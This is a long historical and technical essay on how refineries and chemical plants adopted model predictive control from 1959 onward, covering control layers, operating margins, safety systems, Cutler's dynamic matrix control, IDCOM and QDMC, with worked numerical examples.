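# How refineries and chemical plants came to trust automated optimizing controllers, 1959 to 2026

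## Hazardous plants and the layers that control them

Oil refineries and chemical plants heat and separate raw materials, often under pressure, in equipment that runs day and night. Much of what flows through the pipes will burn or explode if it escapes. Since the 1970s, many of these plants have let a computer decide, about once a minute, how hard to run the equipment and move it towards the limits of temperature, pressure and purity, where the plant earns most. In this method, called model predictive control (MPC), a program predicts how the plant will respond over the coming minutes or hours, computes the best series of adjustments within the limits, makes the first adjustment, and then starts again from fresh measurements. By the end of 1999 there were more than 4,500 MPC applications worldwide, most of them in refineries and petrochemical plants. The textbook *Process Dynamics and Control*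 (Seborg and colleagues, 2011) takes that figure from *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003), which got most of its data from the companies that sold the controllers.

### A column and a cracker

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, describes one at a BP refinery in Texas. The tower was 170 feet tall and 12.5 feet wide, with 70 trays inside. A pump fed it raffinate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons, near the middle. Another pump sent heavy liquid from the bottom through a gas-fired furnace and back in below the lowest tray, which kept hot vapor rising through the tower. The lighter part of the mixture left the top as vapor, and air-cooled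 condensers turned it back into liquid. Some of that liquid, called reflux, returned to the top tray and ran down through the rising vapor, which improved the separation. The heavy part left the bottom for storage through a valve that opened and closed to keep the liquid level steady.

Too much furnace heat raises the pressure in a distillation column. Too much vapor carries droplets up faster than they can fall, and the column floods. If liquid enters at the middle while none leaves at the bottom, the column fills. On March 23, 2005, during a startup at Texas City, operators fed a column for more than three hours with the bottom valve closed. The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the base. Liquid eventually spilled into the pipe at the top, the relief valves opened, and the drum that received the discharge overflowed through its vent stack. A flame or a spark ignited the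 vapor, which exploded.

The other unit that recurs in the history of MPC is the fluid catalytic cracker (FCC), which breaks heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products. Its catalyst is a fine powder that flows like a liquid when gas blows through it. Oil meets the hot catalyst at the foot of a tall pipe, vaporizes, and cracks in about two seconds on the way up, according to the CSB's (2022) report on an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. The reaction coats the catalyst with carbon. The catalyst then drops into a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns the carbon off at about 1,300 to 1,350 degrees Fahrenheit. The clean catalyst flows back to meet more oil.

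The reactor holds flammable oil vapor, the regenerator holds air and fire, and catalyst moves between them continuously. In normal operation, only a balance of pressures keeps the air and the oil vapor apart. At the Superior refinery, a 2015 study put the regenerator's pressure just 3 pounds per square inch (psi) above the reactor's. If the pressure differences that drive the catalyst around the loop disappear, the flow can reverse and air can mix with hydrocarbon.

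The 2018 Superior explosion happened during a shutdown. In 1996 Amoco, which owned Texas City before BP, concluded from 15 years of records that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation. Optimizing controllers add profit mainly during the long steady periods between startups and shutdowns, which are mostly not the most dangerous hours.

### Who moves what, and how often

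A process unit is a section of a plant that does one job, such as a column or a cracker. Engineers sort its variables by what a controller can do about them. A manipulated variable (MV) is one the controller may adjust, such as the flow of fuel to a furnace. A controlled variable (CV) is one it must hold at a target or within a range, such as a pressure or a purity. A disturbance variable (DV) is an influence it can measure but cannot adjust, such as the temperature of the incoming feed.

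Control is difficult because one MV usually affects several CVs, each after its own delay. Seborg and colleagues use a standard model of a small column with two MVs, the reflux and the steam that boils the liquid at the bottom. The CVs are the compositions of the top and bottom products. Adding a tenth of a pound per minute of reflux starts to improve the top product after one minute and eventually raises its light component by 1.28 percentage points. After seven minutes, the bottom product starts to get worse, and it ends up with 0.66 points more of the light component, which should have left at the top. Extra steam purifies the bottom product but, starting three minutes after the move, also undoes the gain at the top. Industrial MPC applications can have 20 MVs and 40 CVs.

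The oldest automatic layer, the PID controller, does not account for most of this. It moves one valve to hold one measurement at its setpoint, the value chosen by a person or another computer. It responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change (the proportional, integral and derivative terms that give it its name). Craig, Aldrich and colleagues (2011), in *Control in the Process Industries*, found that PID loops still dominated the field, largely because they work reasonably well and engineers can usually install them without a model of the process. PID controllers, the operators' displays and the computers above them make up the basic process control system. A console operator monitors this system from a control room, and at Texas City one console operator normally ran three units.

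The layers above the PID loops are slower and cover more of the plant. Jacques Richalet and colleagues, French pioneers of MPC, described four levels in 1978, and the encyclopedia entry *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* (Badgwell and Qin, 2015) describes much the same arrangement in modern plants.

| Level | What runs there | How often | What it covers | What it hands down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
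| 3 | Planning and scheduling | Daily | The whole refinery or plant | Operating targets and prices |
| 2 | Real-time optimizer | Hourly | A group of process units | The best steady temperatures, feed rates and so on |
| 1 | MPC | Every minute | One process unit | Setpoints for the PID loops |
| 0 | PID controllers | Several times a second | One valve each | Valve movements |

Each level uses a different model of the same plant, and engineers have to reconcile them. The hourly optimizer, for example, uses a model based on physics and chemistry, while MPC typically uses a linear model that engineers fit to experiments on the running unit. The division into levels also makes it clear where newer methods could fit. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes learned models that could supply setpoints in place of the optimizer, or control moves in place of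 MPC.

The boundary between Level 1 and Level 0 matters most for trust because MPC usually does not move the valves itself. If the flow of cooling water is one of its MVs, MPC calculates a setpoint for that flow, and the ordinary flow controller moves the valve until the flow matches. MPC is useless without sound PID loops, and Seborg and colleagues warn that faulty basic instruments will make an MPC project fail. The PID loops, however, work without MPC. If someone switches it off, the loops keep holding their current setpoints, and the console operator changes those by hand. This made the new controller easy to try and abandon.

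Before MPC, a layer of special-purpose logic coordinated the PID loops, using extra PID blocks and selectors that passed on the higher or lower of two signals. Qin and Badgwell show a single MPC controller replacing that whole layer. When that controller goes off and the plant falls back on its PID loops, coordinating them is left to the console operator, who may have other units to watch and may not have made these moves for weeks.

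### Why the money lies near the limits

A unit earns more as it takes in more feed, wastes less energy or gets more of the valuable product out of each barrel, until it reaches a limit such as a furnace tube's maximum temperature, a compressor's top speed or a customer's purity specification. Qin and Badgwell treat it as well known that the most profitable operating point often lies where several limits meet. Measurements fluctuate, however, so people leave a margin. McBul, an engineer at OQ Specialty Chemicals in Oman, writes that operators tend to keep a "comfort zone" between the plant and its limits.

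Suppose a temperature must not go above 500 degrees and varies by up to 10 degrees on either side of its average. The operators then hold the average at 490. If a better controller halves the variation to 5 degrees on either side, they can raise the average to 495 and the temperature will still peak at 500.

In this example, halving the temperature swings around 490 earns little by itself, because the plant makes about the same product as before. The gain comes when someone changes the average temperature. Richalet's group made this point in 1978, and Qin and Badgwell call it the basic economic motive for MPC.

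Rhinehart (2025), in *Justify improved control via process economics*, applies the same reasoning to the pressure in a distillation column, with a rule of thumb that the setpoint should sit about three standard deviations inside the limit. In his example the limit is 37.5 and the old setpoint is 35.5, with dips to about 33.5. A column floods more easily at low pressure, so the lowest pressure sets how much vapor it can carry. Steadier control allows a higher setpoint and raises the lowest pressure to about 36, and Rhinehart reads a gain of about 25 percent in vapor from his drawing. The direction of the argument is sound, but the gain looks too large. He gives the flooding rate a square-root response to pressure, and a rate simply proportional to the square root would rise by less than 4 percent between 33.5 and 36.

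Seborg and colleagues compared MPC with a pair of conventional controllers in a simulation of the small column, with one change of target and two disturbances to the feed. With MPC, the accumulated error in the bottom product fell by about a third, and the error in the top product rose slightly. For real plants, Craig and colleagues cite one large vendor's figures of 10 to 20 percent less variation in quality and 3 to 5 percent more throughput. Even though it comes from a seller, the figure for variation is well short of the halving in the worked example. A cut of 10 to 20 percent would move the average in that example from 490 to 491 or 492. That can still be worthwhile in a big refinery, since it applies to every barrel.

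The higher average also leaves less margin below 500. If the controller stops, the temperature varies as widely as it did before, and nobody lowers the setpoint from 495, the temperature will be above 500 about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent at 490 (assuming normally distributed variation). A sudden upset that the controller cannot correct also needs to raise the temperature only half as far to reach 500. A plant that runs at the higher setpoint for profit therefore depends on the controller, or at least on someone lowering the setpoint promptly when it stops.

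### What stands behind the controller

The limits in these examples are operating limits, and the point of danger normally lies beyond them. In Rhinehart's column, the operating limit of 37.5 is one unit below the equipment's own limit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in its guidance on *Control systems* that process control should keep a plant within its normal operating limits, and that protection systems should act at the safe operating limits beyond them.

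When control fails, the protective layers act in a set order, which ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists from prevention to damage control. First an alarm sounds and the console operator tries to correct the fault. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator will typically fail to respond correctly one time in ten. Next, a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down automatically. After that, relief valves open mechanically when the pressure passes a set value (40, 41 and 42 psi for the three on the Texas City tower). Drums and dikes then contain what escapes, and the last layer is the plant's and the town's emergency services. On the Superior cracker, the alarms for a falling pressure difference came at about 3.3 and 2.8 psi. The unit's control computer was to begin closing the catalyst valves at 2 psi and have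 them fully shut at zero.

HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system that a single failure does not disable both. MPC is part of the control system. It can keep a unit away from its alarms and trips for months, but the trips must still work when it fails to do so.

### What counts as trust

Trust in a controller is easier to define by looking at what plants do. The most common measure is the service factor, the share of time a controller is on while its unit is running. A high service factor can mislead, because operators also set the upper and lower limits on each manipulated variable (MV). If they allow the feed rate to move only between 100 and 101, the controller is on but can do almost nothing. The service factor therefore has to be reported with the width of the limits. MPC can also be overruled. The console operator can switch it off or tighten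 its limits, and the shutdown system can stop the unit regardless of what MPC has computed or what the operator prefers.

Badgwell and Qin warn that the benefits of a model predictive control (MPC) application can decline quickly after commissioning, as the process changes and new people start working with the application.

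## The first control computers and the first predictive controllers, 1959 to 1980

On March 15, 1959, Texaco put a digital computer in control of a process unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The date comes from *Travels in Process Reality*, lecture slides by Åström, an engineer who worked on computer control at IBM in the 1960s. The unit used a catalyst to turn light gases into gasoline components. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, calls the installation the first industrial control system built on a digital computer, and counts 103 measurements going in and 14 signals coming out. Five of the 14 signals moved the valves that fed the reactors. The other nine only changed the setpoints of analog controllers, which still moved their own valves. According to the Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control*, the system made the unit run more efficiently and reduced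 spending on replacement catalyst.

### Advice first, then control

The computer came from Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, a company with roots in the US missile program. Two months before the Port Arthur loop closed, the company's director of engineering published *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959), which put the cost of a system at $200,000 to $300,000 and advised customers to pick a process where the gain would repay that within two years. The plan called for engineers to study the process for four to eight months and write equations for its profit, its limits and how its products depended on conditions.

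The installation then went in stages. For the first weeks, the computer only read the instruments, so that engineers could find wiring faults. Next it ran the full control program but printed "operating guides" for the operators, who decided how to use them. Phister expected this stage, now called advisory mode, to last days or weeks. Engineers would also feed the computer false inputs to imitate emergencies and check that it responded as planned. Once the operators and engineers had confidence in it, they would connect its outputs to the controllers one at a time, watching each one. The computer would then be running in closed loop, sending its moves to the plant without a person approving each one. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959), from the same trade journal that July, has a diagram of the halfway stage, in which conventional instruments control the process and a computer supplies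 the guides.

Phister also planned for failures. Separate devices would turn the computer off under specified abnormal conditions and hold the setpoints where they were if it suddenly failed. The operator would then run the unit on its conventional controllers. Phister guessed that this might happen only every couple of months, so he concluded that plants would have to drill operators regularly in taking over. This was a vendor's plan in a trade journal, and plants may not have followed it closely, but it shows that the people selling the first control computers already expected operators to get out of practice.

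Monsanto's ammonia plant at Luling, Louisiana, used the same model of computer, delivered in 1959. *On Stream Computers*, a 1963 article by Laspe, another Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge engineer, described what the computer did. The plant's output was limited by its gas compressors, whose capacity changed with the weather and their mechanical condition. Operators adjusted throughput a few times a shift at best, while the computer adjusted it every eight minutes, keeping the compressors full and setting the flows of gas, steam and air to match. Monsanto's engineers had ranked the computer's objectives, so it pursued the best methane level, for example, only when this did not conflict with maximum flow or the right ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen. They also required that instrument and computer faults set off an alarm without affecting the process. Laspe confirmed that the plant had achieved the expected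 gains but kept the figures confidential.

At Luling, a computer already pushed equipment to a limit to increase profit. But it used steady-state equations and left the ordinary controllers to move the plant from one steady state to the next.

In some paper mills, IBM 1800 computers adjusted the setpoints of analog controllers on the panel. One person who worked with them recalled being "a bit spooked" on first seeing the knobs turn by themselves (*We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, 2011).

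A bolder approach, direct digital control, replaced the analog controllers with a computer that moved the valves. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) began work on it in 1959 with the computer maker Ferranti, for a soda ash plant at Fleetwood in England. When word of the project got out in 1961, engineers at Monsanto quickly arranged a trial on an ethylene unit in Texas City. According to Bennett, this trial started in March 1962 and lasted three months. The Fleetwood system went live that November with 224 measurements and 98 control loops. Bennett writes that it was in service for three years, while the Science Museum Group's catalog entry for the machine, *Argus 200 process control computer*, lists it as installed there until 1969.

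Under direct digital control, a computer failure left the valves without a controller. Many early schemes therefore kept analog controllers as backup on the critical loops. Instrument makers sold electronic PID controllers that took over automatically if the computer failed to update its output within a set time. They had a commercial interest in this arrangement because it sustained the market for their older products. It also let plants use a computer they did not fully trust. By 1965 industry was using more than 1,000 digital computers for control, though it is hard to tell how many controlled valves directly.

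### Why optimal control made little headway

Control theory advanced quickly over the same years. In the early 1960s the mathematician Rudolf Kalman and others worked out how to compute the best possible control of a system from a model of it. In the standard version, the engineer writes linear equations for how the system changes and a score that adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. The theory then gives a fixed table of multipliers that turns the latest estimate of the system's condition into a control action. The method worked well for missiles and spacecraft. Bennett points out that those projects had accurate mechanical models, precise instruments and military budgets.

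Refineries were different in several ways, and Qin and Badgwell list limits first. The standard theory generally did not account for limits, though a unit earns most when it runs close to them. A heavier weight on control effort discourages large moves, but the rule can still give a valve opening of 110 percent. An engineer can cut that back to 100 percent, but the theory does not prove that the reduced answer is the best one.

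Building models of the processes was the next difficulty. Each process unit is different, its behavior changes as its catalyst ages, and deriving its equations from physics and chemistry was seldom worth the cost. Bennett adds that controllers based on such models were as complex as the processes, too complex for the computers of the time. Theodore Williams of Monsanto forecast in 1964 that nobody would achieve dynamic optimization of chemical plants before 1972.

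Åström's own project got around the problem, but it took about 40 person-years of work. Between 1963 and 1966, IBM and the Swedish company Billerud put a paper mill under computer control. Åström's group ran experiments during normal production and fitted their models to the results. The method worked, and an improvement of one percent mattered in the paper industry. But few plants could have afforded a project on that scale for each unit.

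Qin and Badgwell suspect that the most important reason was cultural. Instrument technicians and control engineers in the process industries had either never encountered the theory or thought it impractical. This reason is harder to check than the others and difficult to separate from them, since an engineer who dismissed a method that ignored valve limits had a technical reason for doing so.

The central idea of MPC was in print before any plant used it. In a 1967 textbook on optimal control, Lee and Markus described a cycle of planning ahead, carrying out only the first part of the plan, then measuring and planning again. Industry then developed a version that ran on real units with the models and computers that plants had.

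### Cutler's proposal

Charles Cutler joined Shell as a chemical engineer in 1961. Two years later the company moved him to a group that was trying to optimize a fluid catalytic cracker (FCC). *Dynamic Controller*, a 2003 Control Global profile based on an interview with Cutler, reports that the optimizer worked but always chose an operating point at some combination of limits. The PID controllers had to hold several variables at their limits at once, and they cycled around their setpoints, so the unit could not settle at the optimum.

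Cutler took the problem to the University of Houston, where he was a part-time doctoral student. On August 24, 1969, he wrote to his adviser proposing a new algorithm as his dissertation. The letter became widely available only when Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, published it with some of his later correspondence. Cutler set six criteria:

1. Profit should decide how the manipulated variables (MVs) move. Most optimal control systems of the time minimized an error instead.
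2. The calculation should use what engineers know about the process dynamics to plan future moves, along with the path the controlled variables (CVs) will follow.
3. Feedback should correct for prediction errors and for disturbances.
4. An optimizer often sets a CV at its maximum or minimum, so the CV must approach its setpoint gradually and "must not be exceeded".
5. The calculation should recognize that a valve or compressor has a limited range.
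6. It should handle several CVs with several MVs together.

Cutler described two ways to do the calculation. The simpler one used least squares, which picks the moves that minimize the sum of the squared errors. By his own count, it met four of the six criteria he thought necessary for a computer to run a chemical process at its optimum. It did not deal with profit directly, which he considered a minor gap if an optimizer supplied the setpoints, and it did not recognize the limits on the MVs. To meet the other two criteria, he proposed linear programming, a standard method for finding the most profitable point within a set of limits.

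Cutler wanted to test the method on a real distillation column. If Shell would not let him, he wrote, he would use a simulation.

### The strike of 1973

In 1970 and 1971 Cutler led a control group at Shell's refinery near New Orleans that built an optimizer and a computer control system for the catalytic cracker. By 1973 he was process manager of the catalytic cracking department. Then the refinery's union went on strike, and salaried staff took over running the plant.

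The fullest account comes from an email Cutler wrote in 2010. Manfred Morari, a professor of control engineering who was preparing a lecture on the subject, remembered that the invention happened "somewhere in Texas" and asked Cutler to confirm it. Cutler replied that he had spent three or four months locked in the refinery and had written the program there (Cutler, 2010, *Cutler's Matrix Control*). Because he managed the department, he "did not have to ask anyone for permission" to test it.

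Cutler told Control Global in 2003 that he ran two different experiments. When the staff took over, the existing computer system was already optimizing and controlling the cracker, and he decided to see how it would do without operators intervening. It ran that way for five weeks. He wrote a program for the new method, dynamic matrix control (DMC), only after that. That program used the simpler least-squares calculation and did not consider limits. The five weeks are therefore evidence about the older system, though they probably made it easier to try DMC.

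The DMC program adjusted the fuel to control the outlet temperature of the furnace that heated the cracker's feed. It also accounted for measured disturbances, including the feed rate, the fuel gas quality and the temperature of the incoming feed. Cutler read the effects of the fuel and the furnace's draft damper from plots of plant data. For the effect of the feed temperature, he used a program by a colleague, Brian Ramaker, that fitted a simple model to data. The feed passed through a surge drum before it reached the furnace, so there was some warning when its temperature changed.

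Then the cracker lost a feed pump. According to Cutler, the inlet temperature fell 75 degrees in ten minutes, but the outlet temperature fell only two or three. He estimated, without a comparison run, that a PID controller would normally have let the outlet temperature drop 25 to 30 degrees. This was a severe, unplanned test, but it was a single event that the inventor described thirty years later. The 2003 profile also dates his dissertation to 1967, two years before he proposed it and sixteen before he finished it, so the profile's other dates and durations may be inexact too.

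Cutler had devised the method, written the program and taken charge of the unit it would control, and by his account he needed no one else's agreement to run the trial. The union operators, who would normally have been at the panel and might have objected or switched it off, were outside the gate. The trial seems to have skipped most of the steps in Phister's 1959 plan that brought in other people's judgment, including the stage where operators compare printed advice with what they would have done.

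Still, the trial had real restraints. The program adjusted the fuel to one furnace and nothing else on the cracker, and the plant had about two years' experience with computer control of the same unit. Cutler knew the cracker well and was on site day and night. He also had a strong reason to be careful, because he would have had to answer for a failure, but this was a different kind of safeguard from having someone else check his work. A refinery with a less able engineer would have had the same lack of review, and a failed trial there would be much less likely to appear in histories of control.

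Shell's formal approval came later and concerned patenting and publication. On January 28, 1976, C. C. Williams III, a manager of process engineering, wrote that the company could not patent the technique because it had been "in commercial use for more than one calendar year". Skogestad and Adams conclude that Shell had fully commercialized DMC between 1973 and 1974, though Williams's sentence is consistent with any start before the end of January 1975. Cutler received permission in early 1976 to publish a draft paper, but it seems never to have appeared. According to Skogestad and Adams, Shell kept the method a trade secret until 1980.

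Cutler and Ramaker did present it in April 1979, at a chemical engineering meeting in Houston. According to Skogestad (2025), in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, only attendees of the talk received the paper, and an almost identical version appeared in conference proceedings in August 1980. Morari recalls that listeners found the technique essentially impossible to understand but were intrigued that it worked. Shell also filed for a patent in October 1979, despite Williams's letter, and received it in 1982.

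DMC gained authority within Shell as others in the company used it, and managers who had seen it work on one unit allowed it on the next. Shellegram's *CCU Gets New Computer* (1979), an item in a staff newsletter from Shell's Deer Park complex in Texas, announced the sixth process control computer on a Shell cracker. By the time Cutler left in 1984, Shell had more than 200 DMC applications, but no comparable outside body had approved the method.

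### Richalet and IDCOM

Richalet's group in France had been working on the same problem. Skogestad thinks it unlikely that Richalet and Cutler knew of each other's work before 1979, and Seborg and colleagues' chapter *Model Predictive Control* also treats their work as independent. By 1973 Richalet had a software package called IDCOM (identification and command). The group described applications of IDCOM at a 1976 conference and in a 1978 journal article. Richalet later told Skogestad that the article spent three years under review, and that the word "heuristic" was added to its title to satisfy the reviewers.

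IDCOM also predicted the plant's response from test data, and it included limits on both MVs and CVs from the start. It calculated its moves by repeated approximation, checking the limits as it went. Its designers used a different method from Cutler's to make it cautious. The engineer specified a reference trajectory, a smooth curve from the CV's present value to its setpoint, and IDCOM adjusted the MVs to follow it. A slower curve made the moves gentler and the controller more tolerant of model error.

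Qin and Badgwell summarize three applications from the 1978 article. On the main distillation column of an FCC, IDCOM held key temperatures steady by adjusting product flows, which let the plant draw more of the light product, worth $150,000 a year. On two columns in a polyvinyl chloride plant, it saved $220,000 a year in energy. At a power station, it controlled the temperature and pressure of steam going to a turbine. That process responded faster at high load than at low load, so the engineers varied how often the controller ran according to the load. Both dollar figures come from the developers. They are modest compared with the gains from later multi-unit systems, which may explain why a plant would agree to try the method on one or two columns first.

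Two groups reached similar designs separately, so the 1973 strike looks less decisive than it does in Cutler's story. The strike gave him an early chance to run DMC on a real furnace, but the French record suggests that predictive control would have reached plants in the 1970s anyway. Both groups had working controllers on smaller problems well before 1980, though computers were too weak for large ones, as Cutler complained. Control Global's *Across an ocean and to the frontier of control theory* (2026) therefore overstates the limits of those computers when it says they kept his idea largely theoretical for years.

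### How the DMC calculation works

Shell's patent *Dynamic matrix control method* (Prett, Ramaker and Cutler, 1982) set out the calculation for a fluid catalytic cracker with four manipulated variables: the furnace outlet temperature, the riser temperature, the air flow and the feed rate. The two controlled variables were a pressure and a measure of how close the regenerator was to after-burning, a form of unwanted combustion.

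The model comes from tests on the plant. Engineers change one MV by a fixed step and record each CV every two minutes for 70 minutes, which gives 35 numbers for each pair of MV and CV. Dividing these numbers by the size of the step gives the step-response coefficients, which describe the effect of moving the MV by one unit. The method assumes that a move twice as large has twice the effect and that the effects of several moves add up, so predicting the CVs takes only multiplication and addition, and engineers don't need equations for the chemistry.

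A small example shows the rest. Suppose a furnace has one MV, its fuel flow, and one CV, its outlet temperature. One extra unit of fuel raises the temperature by 0.2 degrees after one interval, 0.5 after two, 0.8 after three and 1.0 after four, where it stays. The operator wants the temperature 10 degrees higher. If the controller makes a single move of *m* units, the predicted errors over the next four intervals are 10 − 0.2*m*, 10 − 0.5*m*, 10 − 0.8*m* and 10 − *m*. Least squares chooses the *m* that makes the sum of their squares as small as possible:

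*m* = 10 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.0) / (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.8² + 1.0²) = 25 / 1.93 ≈ 12.95

The temperature would end up 12.95 degrees higher, about 3 degrees too much. The calculation produces this overshoot because a larger move reduces the big errors in the first two intervals. For a CV at a limit, a 3-degree overshoot violates Cutler's fourth criterion.

If the controller also penalizes the size of the move, by minimizing the same sum plus 1.93 × *m*², the best move becomes 25 / (1.93 + 1.93), or about 6.5 units. This is half as large as before and on its own would raise the temperature by only 6.5 degrees. Engineers call this penalty move suppression. Prett and colleagues included it in the calculation as an extra equation with zero as the target for the move, and a weight that sets how much the equation counts.

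The controller makes that move, waits one interval, and calculates again. It predicts that the first move will raise the temperature by a total of 3.2, then 5.2, then 6.5 degrees, so it computes a second move of 2.6 units to correct the remaining errors. The next two moves are 0.8 and 0.1 units. The table compares this controller with the one without a penalty, which also recalculates at every interval. The model is perfect in both cases.

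| Interval | Move without penalty | Temperature rise | Move with penalty | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

Without the penalty, the controller adds 13 units of fuel and starts removing some of it one interval later. This correction reduces the overshoot from 3 degrees to 0.7. With the penalty, the controller adds fuel in smaller and smaller steps, and the temperature takes about one interval longer to reach its target.

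IDCOM's reference trajectory has a similar effect. If the controller aims to close a third of the remaining gap in each interval, its targets are 3.3, 5.6, 7.0 and 8.0 degrees rather than 10 at once. Least squares without a penalty then gives a first move of about 8.9 units.

Real plants depart from the prediction, and the controller corrects for the difference. Suppose that after the first penalized move the temperature has risen 1.8 degrees instead of the predicted 1.3. The controller adds the extra 0.5 to all its later predictions, and the second move drops from 2.6 to 2.3 units. The correction is the same whether the model was wrong or the fuel gas was richer than usual. Because the predictions can be off, the controller makes only the first move of its plan, then uses the next interval's measurement to compute a better one.

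The controller includes measured disturbances in its prediction in the same way. If the feed turns colder, and tests have shown that this will lower the outlet temperature by 1, 3, 5 and 6 degrees over the next four intervals, the controller adds about 3 units of fuel immediately, before the outlet temperature changes. Cutler's controller was doing something like this when the feed pump failed.

The same arithmetic works with several variables. In the patent's example, the controller plans 15 moves for each of four MVs, so it chooses 60 values to reduce 70 predicted errors. Engineers scale the errors so that they are comparable. If a tenth of a psi matters as much as 10 degrees, they multiply the pressure errors by 100. They can also give a variable more weight for safety reasons. In matrix form, with *S* for the table of coefficients, *e* for the predicted errors and λ for the penalty, the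 planned moves are (*S*ᵀ*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹*S*ᵀ*e*. Computing the inverse is the slow part, but it does not depend on the measurements, so engineers could do it in advance on a larger machine. The plant computer then only had to multiply the errors by stored numbers. The furnace example needs just four (0.05, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.26), so a 1970s minicomputer could easily keep up.

### Why caution helps when the model is wrong

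Seborg and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions can make control worse than it would be with no predictions. The penalty protects against this, though the one-move example shows little of that protection. Suppose the furnace responds twice as strongly as the tests indicated. If the controller made no further moves, the first move would raise the temperature by 26 degrees without the penalty and by 13 with it. Because the controller recalculates every interval, the temperature instead peaks about 4 degrees too high in both versions and then settles. Here the penalty makes the fuel moves gentler but doesn't reduce the overshoot.

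The difference appears when the controller plans more than one move, as practical DMC controllers did. With one move now and another an interval later, least squares without a penalty adds 35.7 units of fuel and then removes 33.8, although 10 units would be enough in the end. The predicted temperatures (7.1, 11.1, 11.7 and 8.7 degrees) are much closer to the target than with a single move. But the plan relies on two very large moves nearly canceling out, which requires an accurate model. The controller also makes only the first move before it calculates a new plan. With the same penalty of 1.93, the plan is to add 5.6 units now and 2.7 next.

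If the furnace responds twice as strongly as the model, the two-move controller without a penalty swings the fuel up and down by dozens of units, and the swings slowly grow. The controller with the penalty overshoots by a little under 4 degrees and then settles, and it would remain stable until the real response was nearly four times the modeled one. Qin and Badgwell mention two effects of the penalty, some protection against model error and a better-behaved numerical solution. Both occur here because the penalty stops the calculation from using huge opposing moves to gain a little predicted accuracy.

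The engineer gives up speed for this, and has to choose the penalty without knowing how wrong the model is. A small penalty that works well on the day of the test may fail when the catalyst has aged, while a large one makes the controller respond too slowly to earn much. Move suppression also doesn't keep the process within its limits, because a series of small moves can still call for more fuel than a fully open valve can supply, or raise a temperature above what is safe for the metal. At the 1980 conference where Cutler and Ramaker presented DMC, their Shell colleagues Prett and Gillette described a version for the cracker itself that had begun to handle limits.

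## How controllers came to handle limits, 1980 to 1995

By the time Prett and Gillette presented their cracker controller in 1980, Shell had completed four installations of it and had two more under way. Basic DMC chose the moves that minimized the squared errors, whether or not a valve could open that far. According to Qin and Badgwell, Prett and Gillette added a check on the predicted position of each manipulated variable (MV). When an MV came close to an absolute limit, their program added an equation to the least-squares problem to push it back into its allowed range.

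The furnace example from the last section shows how such an equation behaves. Without a penalty on moves, the controller called for 12.95 more units of fuel. Suppose the valve can supply only 5. The program adds the equation "the move equals 5" with a weight *W*, which makes the best move (25 + 5*W*) / (1.93 + *W*). A weight of 10 gives 6.3 units, a weight of 100 gives 5.15, and a weight of 1,000 gives 5.02. The move gets closer to 5 but never reaches it, because least squares balances the error in each equation against the errors in the others.

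The extra equation also took computing time. The controller added or dropped it as the state of the plant changed, and each change altered the matrix that engineers had been inverting in advance. Prett and Gillette found a way to keep most of the inversion off-line, so that the plant computer recalculated only the small part for the limits in force at that minute.

### Limits inside the calculation

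A later Shell patent, *Dynamic process control*, filed in November 1983, lists two practical failures of the original method. First, the calculation included no limits on the controlled variables (CVs), so engineers had to keep each setpoint a safety margin inside its limit, which reduced yield. Second, the program checked the limits on the MVs only after computing a set of moves. If a move broke a limit, the program had to compute and check new sets until one passed.

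Shell's answer was to write the limits into the problem from the start. Cutler, Morshedi and Haydel presented the new method, called QDMC, at a conference in 1983, and Garcia and Morshedi (1986), in *Quadratic Programming Solution of Dynamic Matrix Control (QDMC)*, gave the full account. The Q stands for quadratic program, a standard type of problem that asks for the smallest value of a sum of squares subject to a list of inequalities. The sum of squares is the same as in DMC. The inequalities are new, and they are simple because the DMC model is linear:

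- For an MV, the present position plus all the moves planned up to a given interval must stay between the lower and upper limits.
- For a CV, the predicted value is what would happen with no further moves, plus each planned move times its step-response coefficient. That total must stay within limits too.

The same inequality works for a CV that has limits but no setpoint. The patent's example is the temperature in a cracker's regenerator, where too much heat damages the metal.

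Problems of this kind have a single best answer, and ordinary commercial software could find it. When there are several manipulated variables, solving the quadratic program works better than cutting back an impossible move. Suppose a temperature has to rise 10 degrees and each of two burners adds one degree per unit of fuel. With a small, equal penalty on both, the calculation gives each burner 5 units. If the first burner can take only 2 more units, trimming its move leaves the temperature 3 degrees short. The quadratic program gives the first burner 2 units and the second about 8.

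Limits on CVs can make a controller unstable when the process first moves the wrong way. When cold water enters a boiler, for example, steam bubbles collapse and the level falls before it rises. Nikolaou's review of the theory, *Model Predictive Controllers*, uses a process in which raising the input by one unit lowers the output by about 0.125 after two intervals but eventually raises it by 1. If the controller predicts that the output will be 0.1 above its upper limit in two intervals and must remove the excess by then, it has to raise the input by 0.8, which later pushes the output up by 0.8. The next correction has to be larger still. In this example, a controller with a perfect model and a long enough horizon is stable without the limit and unstable with it.

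Garcia and Morshedi had met this problem and dealt with it by checking the predictions against the limits only from a later interval onward, over a stretch they called the "constraint window". In the same example, a window that begins at the tenth interval, where the coefficient is about 0.43, makes the controller lower the input by 0.23. This is the right direction, but the output is allowed to exceed its limit for the first few intervals.

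### A test on a furnace

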